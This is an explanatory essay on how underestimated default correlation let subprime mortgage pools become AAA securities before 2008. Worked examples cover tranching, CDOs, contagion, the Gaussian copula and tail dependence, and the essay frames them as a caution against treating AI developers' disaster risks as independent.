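# Default correlation in the 2008 mortgage securities collapse and what it shows about assuming that AI failures are independent

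## How risky mortgages became top-rated securities

In 2007 and 2008 the market for bonds built from American home loans collapsed. Many of these bonds had carried AAA ratings, the highest grade a credit rating agency gives. The agencies gave these ratings partly because they judged default correlation to be weak. Default correlation is roughly the tendency of borrowers (or bonds) to fail together rather than one at a time. House prices then fell across the country, and a great many borrowers defaulted at once.

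The collapse is a useful test case for anyone who combines risks by assuming they are independent, meaning that knowing about one failure doesn't change the estimated chance of another. A forecaster might make the same assumption about artificial intelligence by giving each company that builds advanced AI its own chance of causing a disaster, then combining those chances as if the companies had nothing in common. To judge whether the mortgage case is a fair warning about such estimates, readers first need to know how a loan to a borrower with bad credit could end up inside a AAA bond.

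### From a loan to a bond

Until the 1970s, American banks usually kept the home loans they made until the borrowers had repaid them. Lenders then began to sell their loans to larger institutions, which pooled them and sold investors bonds paid from the borrowers' repayments. These bonds are called mortgage-backed securities. By 1998, lenders were selling 64 percent of new mortgages in this way, according to *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

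Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the federal government created to support mortgage lending, built this market. They guaranteed the payments on their securities, so investors had little reason to care whether any one borrower paid. But they bought only loans that met their limits on size and credit quality, and most subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit histories, did not meet them. Wall Street banks packaged those loans, usually without a guarantee, so investors' protection had to come from the design of the bonds.

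*Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) follows one real pool of mortgages from start to finish. New Century Financial, then the country's second-largest subprime lender, made the pool's 3,949 loans in the second quarter of 2006. They totaled $881 million, an average of about $223,000 each. Homes in California and Florida secured nearly half of the pool.

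Most of the loans were versions of the 2/28, a mortgage with a fixed rate for two years and a floating rate for the other 28. On the simplest version in this pool, the fixed rate averaged 8.64 percent, and the floating rate was LIBOR, a benchmark for lending between banks, plus 6.22 percentage points. Even if LIBOR never changed, the monthly payment would rise by 14 percent in month 25 and by another 12 percent in month 31. A borrower who began by spending 40 percent of income on the mortgage would then be spending just over 50 percent.

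Ashcraft and Schuermann think lenders probably made such loans because they expected the borrower to refinance before the payment jumped. A borrower could refinance only if the house was still worth enough and a lender was still willing to lend, so thousands of unconnected households were all relying on the same two conditions.

New Century sold the loans to a subsidiary of Goldman Sachs, which sold them to a trust, a legal shell created only for this deal. The trust paid for the loans by issuing bonds. Borrowers' monthly payments then went to a collection firm, which took a fee of half a percent a year and passed the rest to the trust for the bondholders. Patricia Lindsay, a former fraud specialist at New Century, said this changed the meaning of a good loan from "one that pays" to "one that could be sold" in an interview for *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry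 Commission's 2011 final report.

### Cutting the pool into tranches

The trust issued tranches, which were claims on the same pool of loans ranked by who took losses first. Borrowers' payments went to the senior tranches first, so losses fell on the most junior tranche before reaching those above it. If the trust had instead given every investor an equal share in the pool, each share would have been about as risky as the average loan.

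Grouped by their Standard & Poor's ratings, the bonds of the New Century trust looked like this in Ashcraft and Schuermann's figures:

| Classes | Rating | Share of the pool | Cushion below the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (five classes) | AAA | 79.35% | 20.65% |
| M-1 to M-3 | AA+ to AA− | 9.20% | 11.45% |
| M-4 to M-6 | A+ to A− | 4.90% | 6.55% |
| M-7 to M-9 | BBB+ to BBB− | 3.45% | 3.10% |
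| B-1 and B-2 | BB+ and BB | 1.70% | 1.40% |
| X | none | 1.40% | 0% |

The cushion in the last column is called subordination. More than a fifth of the pool's principal had to be lost before the AAA bonds lost any. Nearly four-fifths of a pool of subprime loans therefore became AAA bonds. Moody's, the other agency rating the deal, gave every class the equivalent grade.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission illustrates how losses are distributed with a simpler structure, in which AAA bonds make up 92 percent of the deal, AA bonds 3 percent, BBB bonds 4 percent and a bottom tranche the last 1 percent. If the pool loses 4 percent, the bottom tranche is wiped out and the remaining 3 points of loss fall on the BBB bonds, which lose three-quarters of their principal. The AA and AAA bonds are still paid in full. One more point of loss would wipe out the BBB bonds. A thin tranche in the middle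 of the ranking therefore tends to end up either almost whole or almost worthless, depending on a few points of loss on the pool.

In addition to subordination, surplus interest protected the bonds. Borrowers in the New Century pool were paying more interest than the trust owed to its bondholders and service firms, by about 2.11 percent a year at the start, and this surplus absorbed losses before any bond did. The structure could withstand a fair amount of ordinary bad luck. Dealers estimated that, across the market, losses had to reach about 9 percent of a pool before the average BBB− bond lost any principal.

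### Why buyers wanted AAA

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a bond is to pay as promised. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch dominated the ratings business. Bonds rated BBB− or higher are investment grade, and those rated lower are speculative. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces Fitch's estimates that a AAA corporate bond had a 0.19 percent chance of defaulting within ten years and a BBB− bond a 7.26 percent chance.

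Ratings also limited which bonds many buyers could hold. A public pension fund might allow its managers to hold only investment-grade bonds. American regulators barred insured banks from buying speculative ones, and set the capital that banks had to hold partly by rating. These rules generally did not distinguish a AAA corporate bond from a AAA bond made of mortgages, although the mortgage bond paid more interest. Ashcraft and Schuermann think this did real damage, because investors compared managers with their peers, and a manager who declined the higher-paying bond would fall behind those who bought it. They add that the extra interest should have been a clue that the mortgage bonds were riskier.

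Foreign demand had the same effect. Investors abroad wanted something nearly as safe as US Treasury bonds with a slightly better return, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that they turned to AAA mortgage securities.

The AAA tranches were easy to sell, but the BBB tranches were too risky for cautious buyers, and anyone who bought them would be among the first to take losses.

### The mortgage CDO

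To sell the middle tranches, Wall Street put them through the same process again. A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of bonds or loans whose payments are divided into tranches. Bankers had been making CDOs out of corporate bonds for years. In the late 1990s some began to mix in aircraft leases, mobile home loans and mutual fund fees, believing that variety added safety. Several of these assets then did badly within a few years of one another. *The CDO Machine* (2011), another chapter of the Commission's final report, reports that much of the industry blamed the variety, because no manager could be an expert in both aircraft and mutual funds. Managers moved into mortgages, which they believed they understood. This was an odd response, because it made the new pools less diversified, with only a single kind of asset.

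A mortgage CDO is a CDO whose pool consists mainly of tranches of mortgage-backed securities. Its manager bought BBB and A tranches from many different deals, pooled them and issued a new set of ranked bonds, most of which again received AAA ratings. The agencies justified those ratings by diversification, believing that if one BBB tranche went bad, a second had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time. Eventually, CDO managers were buying virtually all of the BBB tranches that the mortgage market produced. Joe Donovan, a Credit Suisse banker, told a conference that "we created the investor" because nobody else had stepped up to buy them.

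Hedge funds often bought the bottom tranche of a CDO, and most of the middle tranches went to other CDOs. Kleros Real Estate Funding III, a mortgage CDO underwritten by the Swiss bank UBS, sold at least half of its tranches below AAA to other CDOs. The banks that arranged the deals, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, often kept the top tranche, and the insurer AIG sold protection against losses on CDO tranches. These firms believed the models and thought they were holding or insuring the safest part of the CDO.

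### The arithmetic of two bonds

None of this makes the loans themselves any safer. Coval and colleagues use an example small enough to check by hand to show how ranking the claims on a risky pool can still produce some claims that are safe.

In a simple example, two bonds each pay $1, or nothing if they default, and each has a 10 percent chance of default. An issuer pools them and sells two claims of $1 each. The junior claim takes the first dollar of loss, so it fails if either bond defaults. The senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, so the senior claim is a tenth as likely to fail as either bond.

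Now suppose that the defaults are perfectly correlated, so that either both bonds survive or both default. The senior claim then fails 10 percent of the time, as often as either bond alone, so the ranking has not made it any safer. If the correlation is positive but imperfect, the senior claim fails between 1 and 10 percent of the time.

Correlation makes the junior claim, by contrast, less likely to fail. It fails 19 percent of the time under independence (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) and only 10 percent under perfect correlation. In both cases the two claims' failure probabilities add up to 20 percent, because the pool's average loss is the same however its defaults cluster. Correlation changes only how that average loss is divided between the claims. An investor who owned the entire pool could ignore correlation when calculating the average loss, but the owner of the senior claim could not.

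Pooling more bonds strengthens this effect. With three such bonds and three claims, again assuming independence, the senior claim fails only when all three bonds default, which happens 0.1 percent of the time. The middle claim fails when at least two bonds default, 2.8 percent of the time, and the junior claim fails when any bond defaults, 27.1 percent of the time. Two-thirds of the money is now in claims that are safer than the individual bonds, up from half with two bonds.

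A mortgage CDO repeats this process with the junior claims from earlier pools. In the two-bond example, the junior claim has a 19 percent chance of failure. Suppose it is combined with an identical junior claim from a second pool, and new senior and junior claims are issued on the pair. The new senior claim fails only if both of the old junior claims fail. If all four bonds are independent, the probability of that is 0.19 × 0.19, or about 3.6 percent. The old junior claims were nearly twice as likely to fail as the original bonds, but the new senior claim is little more than a third as likely to fail as those bonds.

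This second round depends on independence even more than the first, because defaults must now be independent between the pools as well as within them. Suppose the two bonds in each pool are still independent of each other, but each has a twin in the other pool that defaults exactly when it does. The two junior claims then always fail together, so the new "senior" claim fails 19 percent of the time, which makes it riskier than any of the bonds it came from. Real pools were never exact twins, but subprime pools from the same year contained similar loans, often in the same states, to borrowers who were counting on the same chance to refinance.

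### How large the market became

Lenders made $96.8 billion of subprime mortgages in 1996 and about $600 billion in 2006. Subprime loans were 22 percent of all mortgages made in 2006 according to Coval and colleagues, and 23.5 percent according to the archive of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Lenders intended to sell most of these loans. The volume of subprime securities issued in 2006 equaled about 75 percent of the volume of new subprime loans, up from 46 percent in 2001.

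Roughly 60 percent of structured products worldwide (securities made by pooling and tranching) were rated AAA, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bond issues. This gap shows how much of the world's supposedly safest debt had come to depend on this kind of calculation. It does not prove that the ratings were wrong, since tranching is meant to produce AAA bonds and the three-bond example shows that it can work. A growing share of this debt depended on the calculation twice, because more CDOs were being built from other structured securities. Such CDOs rose from 2.6 percent of all CDOs by value in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006.

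In the two-bond pool, the estimate of the senior claim's risk can be wrong by a factor of ten even when every assumption about the individual bonds is correct. An estimate of AI risk that starts from a separate probability for each developer also needs an assumption about how those probabilities combine. How much did the safety of a real senior tranche depend on an assumption about joint failure, and how much does an estimate of AI risk across many developers depend on one?

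## Independence, default correlation and the limit of diversification

The two-bond example compared independence with perfect correlation. Defaults on real loans are partly correlated, and the safety of a senior tranche depends on how strongly.

Two defaults are independent if the chance of both happening equals the product of their separate chances, P(A) × P(B). In a larger pool, defaults are independent only if this rule holds for every group of loans, not just every pair.

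Default correlation measures how far a pair of loans departs from this rule. Give each loan a variable that equals 1 if the loan defaults and 0 if it doesn't. The default correlation is the ordinary correlation between two such variables. When both loans have the same default probability p, Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, write it as

ρ = (P(both) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

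The numerator is the extra chance of joint default, beyond what independence implies. The denominator is the variance of one loan's variable, and dividing by it means that ρ equals 1 when the loans always default together. (Copula models use a second kind of correlation, latent correlation, which takes a different value for the same loans.)

Rearranging the formula gives P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p). In the earlier example, where each bond had a 10 percent chance of default, a correlation of 0.1 raises the senior claim's chance of failure from 1 percent to 1.9 percent. The proportional increase is larger when defaults are rarer. If each bond had only a 1 percent chance of default, the same correlation would make joint default almost eleven times as likely as under independence.

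### Why adding loans stops helping

Suppose a pool holds n loans of equal size, each with default probability p, and every pair has default correlation ρ. The variance of the number of defaults has two parts. Each of the n loans contributes its own variance, p(1 − p). Each loan also has a covariance of ρp(1 − p) with each of the other n − 1 loans, which adds n(n − 1) such terms. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the share of the pool that defaults:

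p(1 − p)[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

Under independence, ρ is zero and the variance is p(1 − p)/n, so an investor can make it as small as they like by adding loans. If ρ is positive, adding loans still shrinks the 1/n term, but the term containing ρ grows, and the variance approaches p(1 − p)ρ without ever falling below it.

Because of this floor, a correlated pool of any size is no better diversified, as measured by variance, than 1/ρ independent loans. At a correlation of 0.17, that is about six loans. *Statement of Gary Witt* (Witt, 2010) gives the 1/ρ limit as a rule of thumb for the diversity score, Moody's count of the independent bonds equivalent to a pool. Witt, a former managing director at Moody's, was testifying to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

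### Ten loans in good years and bad

Witt's testimony also contains a small example of a senior claim. Ten independent bonds, which could just as well be loans, each have a 5 percent chance of default, and a default wipes out the whole loan. The senior claim covers 70 percent of the pool, so it loses money only if four or more loans default. The binomial formula puts the chance of that at 0.103 percent, or about one in 970. (Witt adds rounded figures and gets 0.11 percent, which he equates to a rating of about Aa2, two steps below Moody's top grade.)

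Now suppose the loans pass through good years and bad ones. Each year has a 90 percent chance of being good. Each loan has a 2 percent chance of default in a good year and a 32 percent chance in a bad one. Within either kind of year, the loans still default independently of one another. This is conditional independence, which holds only once the state of the shared cause (here, the kind of year) is fixed.

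The average default probability is still 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32%, or 5 percent. But the chance that two given loans both default is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.32², or 1.06 percent, compared with 0.25 percent under independence. The default correlation is therefore (0.0106 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or about 0.17. Four or more loans default in 40.4 percent of bad years and about 0.003 percent of good ones, or 4.05 percent of all years. This makes the senior claim 39 times as likely to lose money as it was under independence.

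| Defaults among ten loans | Independent loans | Good and bad years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.87% | 73.75% |
| One | 31.51% | 16.00% |
| Two | 7.46% | 3.48% |
| Three | 1.05% | 2.72% |
| Four or more | 0.10% | 4.05% |

The whole pool loses an average of half a loan a year in both cases, but the owner of the senior claim would lose about 60 times as much on average in the second case as in the first.

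The correlated pool also has more years without any default, 74 percent against 60 percent, so it often looks like the safer of the two. If each year's state is independent of the last, the chance of ten years without a bad one is 35 percent. An analyst who estimated the default rate from such a decade would get about 2 percent and see no sign of clustering.

The next table shows the variance approaching its floor as the pool grows. It keeps the two kinds of year and changes only the number of loans. Standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is in percentage points of the pool.

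| Loans in the pool | Standard deviation, independent | Standard deviation, good and bad years | Chance that more than 30% default, independent | Chance that more than 30% default, good and bad years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 0.10% | 4.0% |
| 20 | 4.9 | 10.0 | 0.003% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 9.2 | practically zero | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 9.0 | practically zero | 9.1% |

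If defaults are independent, going from ten loans to 20 cuts the senior claim's chance of loss to about one in 29,500, which Witt calls clearly Aaa. With good and bad years, the same step makes the senior claim slightly more likely to lose money. In a large pool, the share of loans that default settles close to the rate for that kind of year, and the bad-year rate of 32 percent is just above the senior claim's 30 percent cushion. With a 40 percent cushion, a larger pool would have made the senior claim safer. Diversification reduces the risk from individual loans but not the risk of a bad year, so the safety of the senior claim in a large pool depends on whether its cushion is larger than the losses in a bad year.

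Frey and McNeil prove a general version of this. When a single shared factor drives a large pool of conditionally independent loans, the severe losses depend essentially on how extreme that factor can get. Those losses grow in proportion to the pool, so adding more loans of the same kind does not diversify it further.

### What a pairwise correlation leaves out

Someone who ignored a default correlation of 0.17 between loans would underestimate the senior claim's risk by a factor of 39. They could easily make this mistake if they examined the loans two at a time, because whether one loan defaults explains only about 3 percent (0.17 squared) of the variance in whether another does.

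Knowing that the default correlation is 0.17 isn't enough to determine the joint risk. Suppose bad years come once in a hundred instead of once in ten, with a default rate of 94.5 percent, and the rate in every other year is 4.1 percent. The average is still 5 percent and the default correlation is still 0.17. The chance of four or more defaults falls to about 1 percent, but the chance that all ten loans default rises to about 0.6 percent, some 5,000 times what it was with the milder, more frequent bad years.

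The lecture notes *An Introduction to Copulas* (Haugh, 2016) list as a common fallacy the belief that each variable's distribution and the correlations between variables are enough to determine their joint distribution. *Severe Loss Probabilities in Portfolio Credit Risk Models* (Babbs and Johnson, 1999) calculates how much the chance of severe losses can vary when the default probability and correlation are fixed. For 1,000 loans with a default probability of 5 percent and a default correlation of 0.077, the standard industry models gave a 3.3 or 3.4 percent chance of 200 or more defaults. Other distributions with the same default probability and correlation gave anywhere from zero to 14.1 percent, or up to 10.5 percent if the defaults have to be conditionally independent. For 500 or more defaults, the industry models gave between 0.04 and 0.11 percent, and the highest possible figure under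 conditional independence was 1.5 percent.

Two-state mixtures like the ones above produce those conditionally independent extremes. Babbs and Johnson admit that an economy with exactly two states would be strange, but smoother distributions can come arbitrarily close to the extremes. The industry models agreed largely because their assumptions about the shape of the distribution were similar, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

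### When the shared cause is ignorance

The good and bad years were facts about the economy. The same numbers can describe a gap in what an analyst knows.

Suppose one lender made every loan in a pool, and an analyst is 90 percent sure that the lender checked its borrowers' incomes. If it did, each loan has a 2 percent chance of default. If it didn't, each has a 32 percent chance. This example has no recession, and given the true rate the loans default independently. But the analyst doesn't know the true rate and has to average over both possibilities, so the figures are the same as before: 5 percent for one loan, 1.06 percent for a given pair, and 4.05 percent for four or more out of ten.

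When one loan defaults, the probability that the lender skipped the checks rises from 10 percent to 64 percent (0.1 × 0.32 / 0.05), and the estimated chance that the next loan defaults rises from 5 percent to 21 percent. The defaults are dependent even though the first did not cause the second, because the first gives the analyst information about both loans.

A theorem of Bruno de Finetti generalizes this equivalence. If an analyst has no reason to treat any loan in an indefinitely long sequence differently from any other, the analyst's probabilities must have the same form as in the example. It is as if chance first picked a default rate and the loans then defaulted independently at that rate. *Comparison Results for Exchangeable Credit Risk Portfolios* applies the theorem to pools of loans. The mathematics is the same whether the unknown rate reflects next year's economy or the analyst's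 ignorance. An analyst can therefore be right on average about the individual default probability and still be wrong to multiply it across loans, if the same uncertainty about it applies to all of them.

The two cases differ over time. Good and bad years alternate, so an investor who holds such pools for decades can expect the results to average out. But a mistake about the lender's checks affects every pool from that lender until someone discovers it.

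*Measuring Portfolio Credit Risk Correctly* (Tarashev, 2009) estimates how much uncertainty about default probability and correlation matters for an investor with reasonably good data. From ten years of records on 200 borrowers, the investor estimates a default probability of 1 percent and a latent correlation of 20 percent. Allowing for error in both estimates, rather than treating them as exact, raises the portfolio's value at risk (the loss it has only a small, fixed chance of exceeding) by 27 percent. Doubling the number of years in the data halves this adjustment, but adding borrowers helps much less. Borrowers observed in the same year have all been through the same economy, and these shared conditions limit both diversification and how much an analyst can learn from a large sample of loans.

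Investors can also miss a shared factor altogether. *Frailty Correlated Default*, a study of American companies between 1979 and 2004, found strong evidence of common factors that the best available measurements did not capture. On its test portfolios, estimates that left out these factors understated extreme losses tenfold.

### Common shocks and contagion

In every example so far, the loans defaulted together because something affected all of them. One default can also directly cause another, which is called contagion. Conditional independence then fails, because one borrower's default changes another's chance of defaulting even when the state of the economy is held fixed.

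Suppose two loans each have a 5 percent chance of defaulting for reasons of their own, and any such default has a 10 percent chance of causing the other loan to default. Each loan then defaults 5.475 percent of the time, and both default 1.2 percent of the time. The default correlation is again 0.17, so an analyst could not tell from the correlation alone whether contagion or a common shock was at work. The distinction matters for preventing defaults, because rescuing one borrower lowers the other's chance of default from 5.475 to 5 percent under contagion but leaves it unchanged under a common shock. Contagion also raises the average number of defaults, whereas the good and bad years only changed how defaults clustered.

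Foreclosures in the American housing crisis clustered by neighborhood, which could reflect either contagion or a shared local shock. Goodstein, Hanouna and colleagues (2011) tried to separate the two in *Are Foreclosures Contagious?* They followed about 168,500 mortgages from 2005 to 2009, controlling for changes in house prices, local unemployment, and the characteristics of borrowers and loans. An increase of one standard deviation in the foreclosure rate of nearby zip codes raised a borrower's chance of default by as much as 24 percent. Foreclosures within five miles had this effect, but those five to ten miles away did not. A local economic shock would probably have reached both areas.

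The effect was strongest among borrowers who owed far more than their house was worth but probably could have kept paying. Goodstein and colleagues suggest that these borrowers learned from their neighbors how to walk away from a mortgage, or felt less shame once others had done so. The controls cannot rule out every hidden local cause, but an unmeasured drop in local incomes would not easily explain a pattern concentrated among people who could probably afford to pay.

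*Foreclosure Contagion and the Neighborhood Spillover Effects of Mortgage Defaults* (Gupta, 2019) uses a cleaner method. Administrative details in adjustable-rate contracts, such as which interest rate index they followed, gave some borrowers larger payment increases than others, so the resulting foreclosures did not simply reflect the state of the neighborhood. Each foreclosure filing led to 0.3 to 0.6 additional completed foreclosures within a tenth of a mile.

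Small local effects like these could add up. Huang, Nelson and Ross (2021), in *Foreclosure Spillovers within Broad Neighborhoods*, estimate that spillovers explain 61 percent of the increase in the gap between neighborhoods' rates of new foreclosure filings in San Diego County. Their method cannot separate the effect of neighbors' foreclosures from the effect of neighbors owing more than their houses were worth.

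Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007), in *Common Failings*, tested whether 495 defaults among 2,770 American firms were independent once each firm's estimated default rate was taken into account. They used these rates to divide time into periods that each had one expected default. If the defaults had been conditionally independent, they would have been spread randomly across the periods, but they were more clustered. Common factors in the estimated rates accounted for much of the clustering, but not all of it.

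The test could also have failed because the estimated rates left out a common factor, as Das and colleagues acknowledge. Lando and Nielsen (2010), in *Correlation in corporate defaults*, estimated the rates differently and could no longer reject conditional independence with the same tests on almost the same defaults. Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler (2018), in *Exploring the sources of default clustering*, allowed for both measured and hidden common factors and still found strong evidence of contagion. Their result is more persuasive than the earlier test's because it accounts for common factors that the estimated rates might have left out.

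In housing, the two mechanisms can reinforce each other. Earlier studies that Goodstein and colleagues cite found that a foreclosed home lowers the value of the houses around it, which leaves more neighbors owing more than their homes are worth. A model that treats loans as independent once house prices are known can allow for a fall in prices. But if it treats that fall as a fixed input, it leaves out the part that defaults cause and so understates how far prices could fall.

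## The Gaussian copula and tail dependence

A default probability and a pairwise correlation don't determine how often a senior tranche loses money, so anyone who prices or rates a tranche has to assume a full joint distribution. From the late 1990s, banks and rating agencies mostly used the Gaussian copula. It allows for mass default, although a user who picks a low enough correlation can make mass default look practically impossible. Critics later blamed the copula for the crisis, often because its "tail dependence" is zero, which they wrongly took to mean that it ruled out mass default.

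### What a copula does

When each possible value of an uncertain quantity, such as the time until a borrower defaults, is replaced with its percentile, the percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original distribution. A copula is a joint distribution of such percentiles for several quantities. It describes how the quantities move together, but not how each behaves alone.

The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution can be split into the separate distributions and a copula. If the quantities are continuous, the copula is unique. Haugh sets out the converse, that any copula will join any set of separate distributions into a valid joint distribution. This made copulas convenient in finance, because an analyst could estimate each borrower's default probability first and choose the copula afterwards. But it also means that the default probabilities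 don't help the analyst choose, since they are compatible with every copula.

Suppose two loans each have a 5 percent chance of default. The copula for independence multiplies the two probabilities, which gives a 0.25 percent chance that both default. The copula for perfect dependence takes the smaller of the two probabilities, which is 5 percent. The Gaussian copula uses the dependence structure of the multivariate normal distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve, and for positive correlations it gives a result between these extremes. At a correlation of 0.30, the chance that both default is 0.71 percent.

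### Vasicek's loan portfolio

The first such model in finance came from Diversified Corporate Loans, a firm that the probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek joined in 1983. The firm wanted banks to swap loans concentrated in one region or industry for shares in a much larger pool. Banks weren't interested, and the business failed. But to set the terms of a swap, Vasicek had needed the probability of many defaults at once, and companies sharing an economy clearly would not default independently. According to *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014), a history based on 114 interviews with market participants, Vasicek had almost no data on how strongly defaults were related and simply used the most familiar correlation structure, the multivariate normal.

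In the model, a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the loan falls due. Each borrower has a hidden variable X, a standardized measure of the change in its assets:

X = √ρ·M + √(1 − ρ)·Z

M is a factor common to all borrowers, such as the state of the economy, and Z is the borrower's own luck. M and all the Zs are independent standard normal variables. The borrower defaults if X falls below a threshold c, which the analyst sets to match the borrower's default probability. For a probability of 5 percent, c is −1.645. The latent correlation ρ is the correlation between any two borrowers' Xs.

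The defaults are conditionally independent given M, as in the example of good and bad years, but with a continuous range of years in place of two kinds. The default probability for a given M is

p(M) = Φ((c − √ρ·M) / √(1 − ρ))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the factor is three standard deviations bad, so M = −3. At a latent correlation of 0.04, the numerator is −1.645 + 0.6 and the denominator is 0.98, which gives Φ(−1.07), or about 14 percent. At 0.30, the numerator is −1.645 + 1.643, or almost zero, and about half of the loans default.

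| Common factor M | Chance of a draw this low or lower | Default rate, latent correlation 0.04 | Default rate, latent correlation 0.30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | 84% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| −1 | 16% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 10.2% | 25.6% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 14.3% | 49.9% |

Both default rates average 5 percent over all values of M. In ordinary years the more correlated pool looks safer, as it did in the ten-loan example.

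In a very large pool, the share of loans that default settles at p(M). This let Vasicek (1991), in *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution*, write down the whole distribution of that share, L:

P(L ≤ x) = Φ((√(1 − ρ)·Φ⁻¹(x) − c) / √ρ)

The word "Gaussian" describes the hidden variables, but the losses themselves are far from bell-shaped. In *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, Vasicek (2002) considers a large pool of loans with a default probability of 1 percent and a latent correlation of 0.4. A lender that wants only a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing more than its capital needs enough to cover a loss 11 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.1 if losses followed a bell curve. Vasicek also simulated a real bank's portfolio of 479 unequal loans using fourteen common factors, and the one-factor formula still fitted the tail of the losses reasonably well. This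 supports using one factor as a shortcut, but it doesn't test whether real defaults follow the Gaussian pattern.

### Two numbers called correlation

Confusing latent correlation with default correlation can produce large errors. With a latent correlation of 0.27 and a default probability of 5 percent, the chance of joint default under the bivariate normal distribution is 0.653 percent. The default correlation is therefore (0.00653 − 0.0025) / 0.0475, or about 0.085, which is less than a third of the latent correlation.

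The conversion also depends on the default probability. With a default probability of 1 percent, the same latent correlation of 0.27 gives a default correlation of only 0.039. *Modelling Dependent Defaults* (Frey and McNeil, 2001) uses a pool built to resemble a real bank's loans, with a default probability of 0.5 percent and a latent correlation of 0.038. The default correlation in that pool was just 0.0018. In the other direction, the default correlation of 0.17 in the good and bad years corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.44.

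### From CreditMetrics to Li

J.P. Morgan built Vasicek's approach into CreditMetrics, a system for measuring credit risk that it released in 1997. KMV, which Vasicek had by then joined, helped with the correlations. Few lenders would have believed a model in which every company was equally likely to fail, so CreditMetrics dropped the uniform pool. It generated a very large number of scenarios from correlated normal random numbers and counted the defaults in each. It recorded whether a company defaulted within a single period, such as a year, but not when.

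*On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) added the time of default. Li had trained in actuarial science and statistics and had taught alongside the actuary Jacques Carriere, who was studying annuities that keep paying after one spouse dies. Insurers usually priced these annuities as if the spouses' deaths were independent, although one spouse's death was known to raise the other's risk of dying. Carriere and two colleagues used a copula to link the spouses' lifetimes, which lowered the estimated value of a joint annuity by about 5 percent. Li modeled companies the same way, with default in place of death.

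The method starts with a distribution of default times for each company, which Li preferred to derive from current bond and swap prices because ratings reacted slowly. A computer then draws correlated normal variables, one per company, converts each to a percentile and finds the default time at that percentile. Over one year, this gives exactly the joint default probabilities of CreditMetrics, so Li showed that CreditMetrics had been using a Gaussian copula without calling it one. But Li's version covered any horizon, and many of the new credit contracts lasted five or ten years. It also showed that the default correlation between two companies rises with the length of the period.

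One of Li's examples is a two-year contract on five companies that pays $1 when the first of them defaults. Each company defaults at a rate of 10 percent a year, and the interest rate is also 10 percent. If defaults are independent, the contract is worth 58 cents. If they are perfectly correlated, it is worth 16 cents, the same as a contract on one company. As with the junior claim in the two-bond pool, correlation makes it less likely that any company will default.

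Li rejected the assumption that defaults were independent as "obviously not realistic". Li described several copulas without claiming that the Gaussian one was right, and said that the problem of joining the separate distributions has no unique solution. MacKenzie and Spears think the Gaussian copula prevailed because it was simple and familiar, ran easily on existing software and matched a system that many banks already used.

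### Tail dependence

Haugh compares 5,000 pairs of normal variables drawn with a Gaussian copula to 5,000 pairs drawn with a Gumbel copula. Each variable has the same distribution in both samples, and the correlation is about 0.7 in both, but the Gumbel pairs are much more likely to make large moves together.

Tail dependence measures this difference at the very edge of the distribution. For bad outcomes, its coefficient is

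λ = lim (as q → 0) P(X₂ is in its worst fraction q, given that X₁ is in its worst fraction q)

In terms of the copula C, this is the limit of C(q, q)/q.

For the Gaussian copula, λ is zero at any correlation below 1. Suppose X₁ has taken a very low value x. X₂ is then normal with mean ρx and variance 1 − ρ². To be as low as x, X₂ would have to fall at least |x|·√((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) standard deviations below that mean. This distance grows without limit as x becomes more extreme, so the probability that X₂ is as low as x shrinks to zero. C(q, q)/q has the same limit as twice this probability, so λ is zero.

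The Student-t copula starts from the same correlated normal variables but divides all of them by one shared random number, √(W/ν). W has a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom, and a lower ν makes very small values of the divisor more likely. When the divisor is close to zero, every variable in the pool moves far from its average at once. A very low X₁ is therefore a sign that the divisor is small, in which case X₂ is also likely to be extreme. The distance that X₂ has to fall, measured against its own wider spread, no longer grows without limit. This gives

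λ = 2·t(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)))

where t is the Student-t distribution function with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. With four degrees of freedom and ρ = 0.3, the square root is 1.64 and λ is about 0.16. Even at ρ = 0 it is about 0.08, because the variables still share the divisor. In a t copula, then, zero correlation does not mean independence.

### Warnings before the crisis

Mathematicians in Zurich published warnings about this well before 2007, some in *Risk*, a magazine that the industry's modelers read. In 1999, Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann told risk managers in *Pitfalls and alternatives* that correlation is a misleadingly simple measure of how risks depend on one another, and offered another way to handle dependence. In 2001, Frey, McNeil and Nyfeler applied the point to the credit models descended from Vasicek's in *Copulas and credit models*, warning that these models could expose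 their users to considerable model risk.

Frey and McNeil quantified that risk by simulating 10,000 loans, each with a default probability of 0.5 percent and a latent correlation of 0.038 with every other loan. Under the Gaussian copula, the 99th percentile was 157 defaults. Under a t copula with four degrees of freedom and the same inputs, it was 1,074. In a riskier pool, with a default probability of 7.5 percent and a latent correlation of 0.092, switching from the Gaussian to the t copula raised the 99th percentile from 2,206 to 3,916. They advised against setting up such a model from default probabilities and latent correlations alone.

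### Does zero tail dependence rule out mass default?

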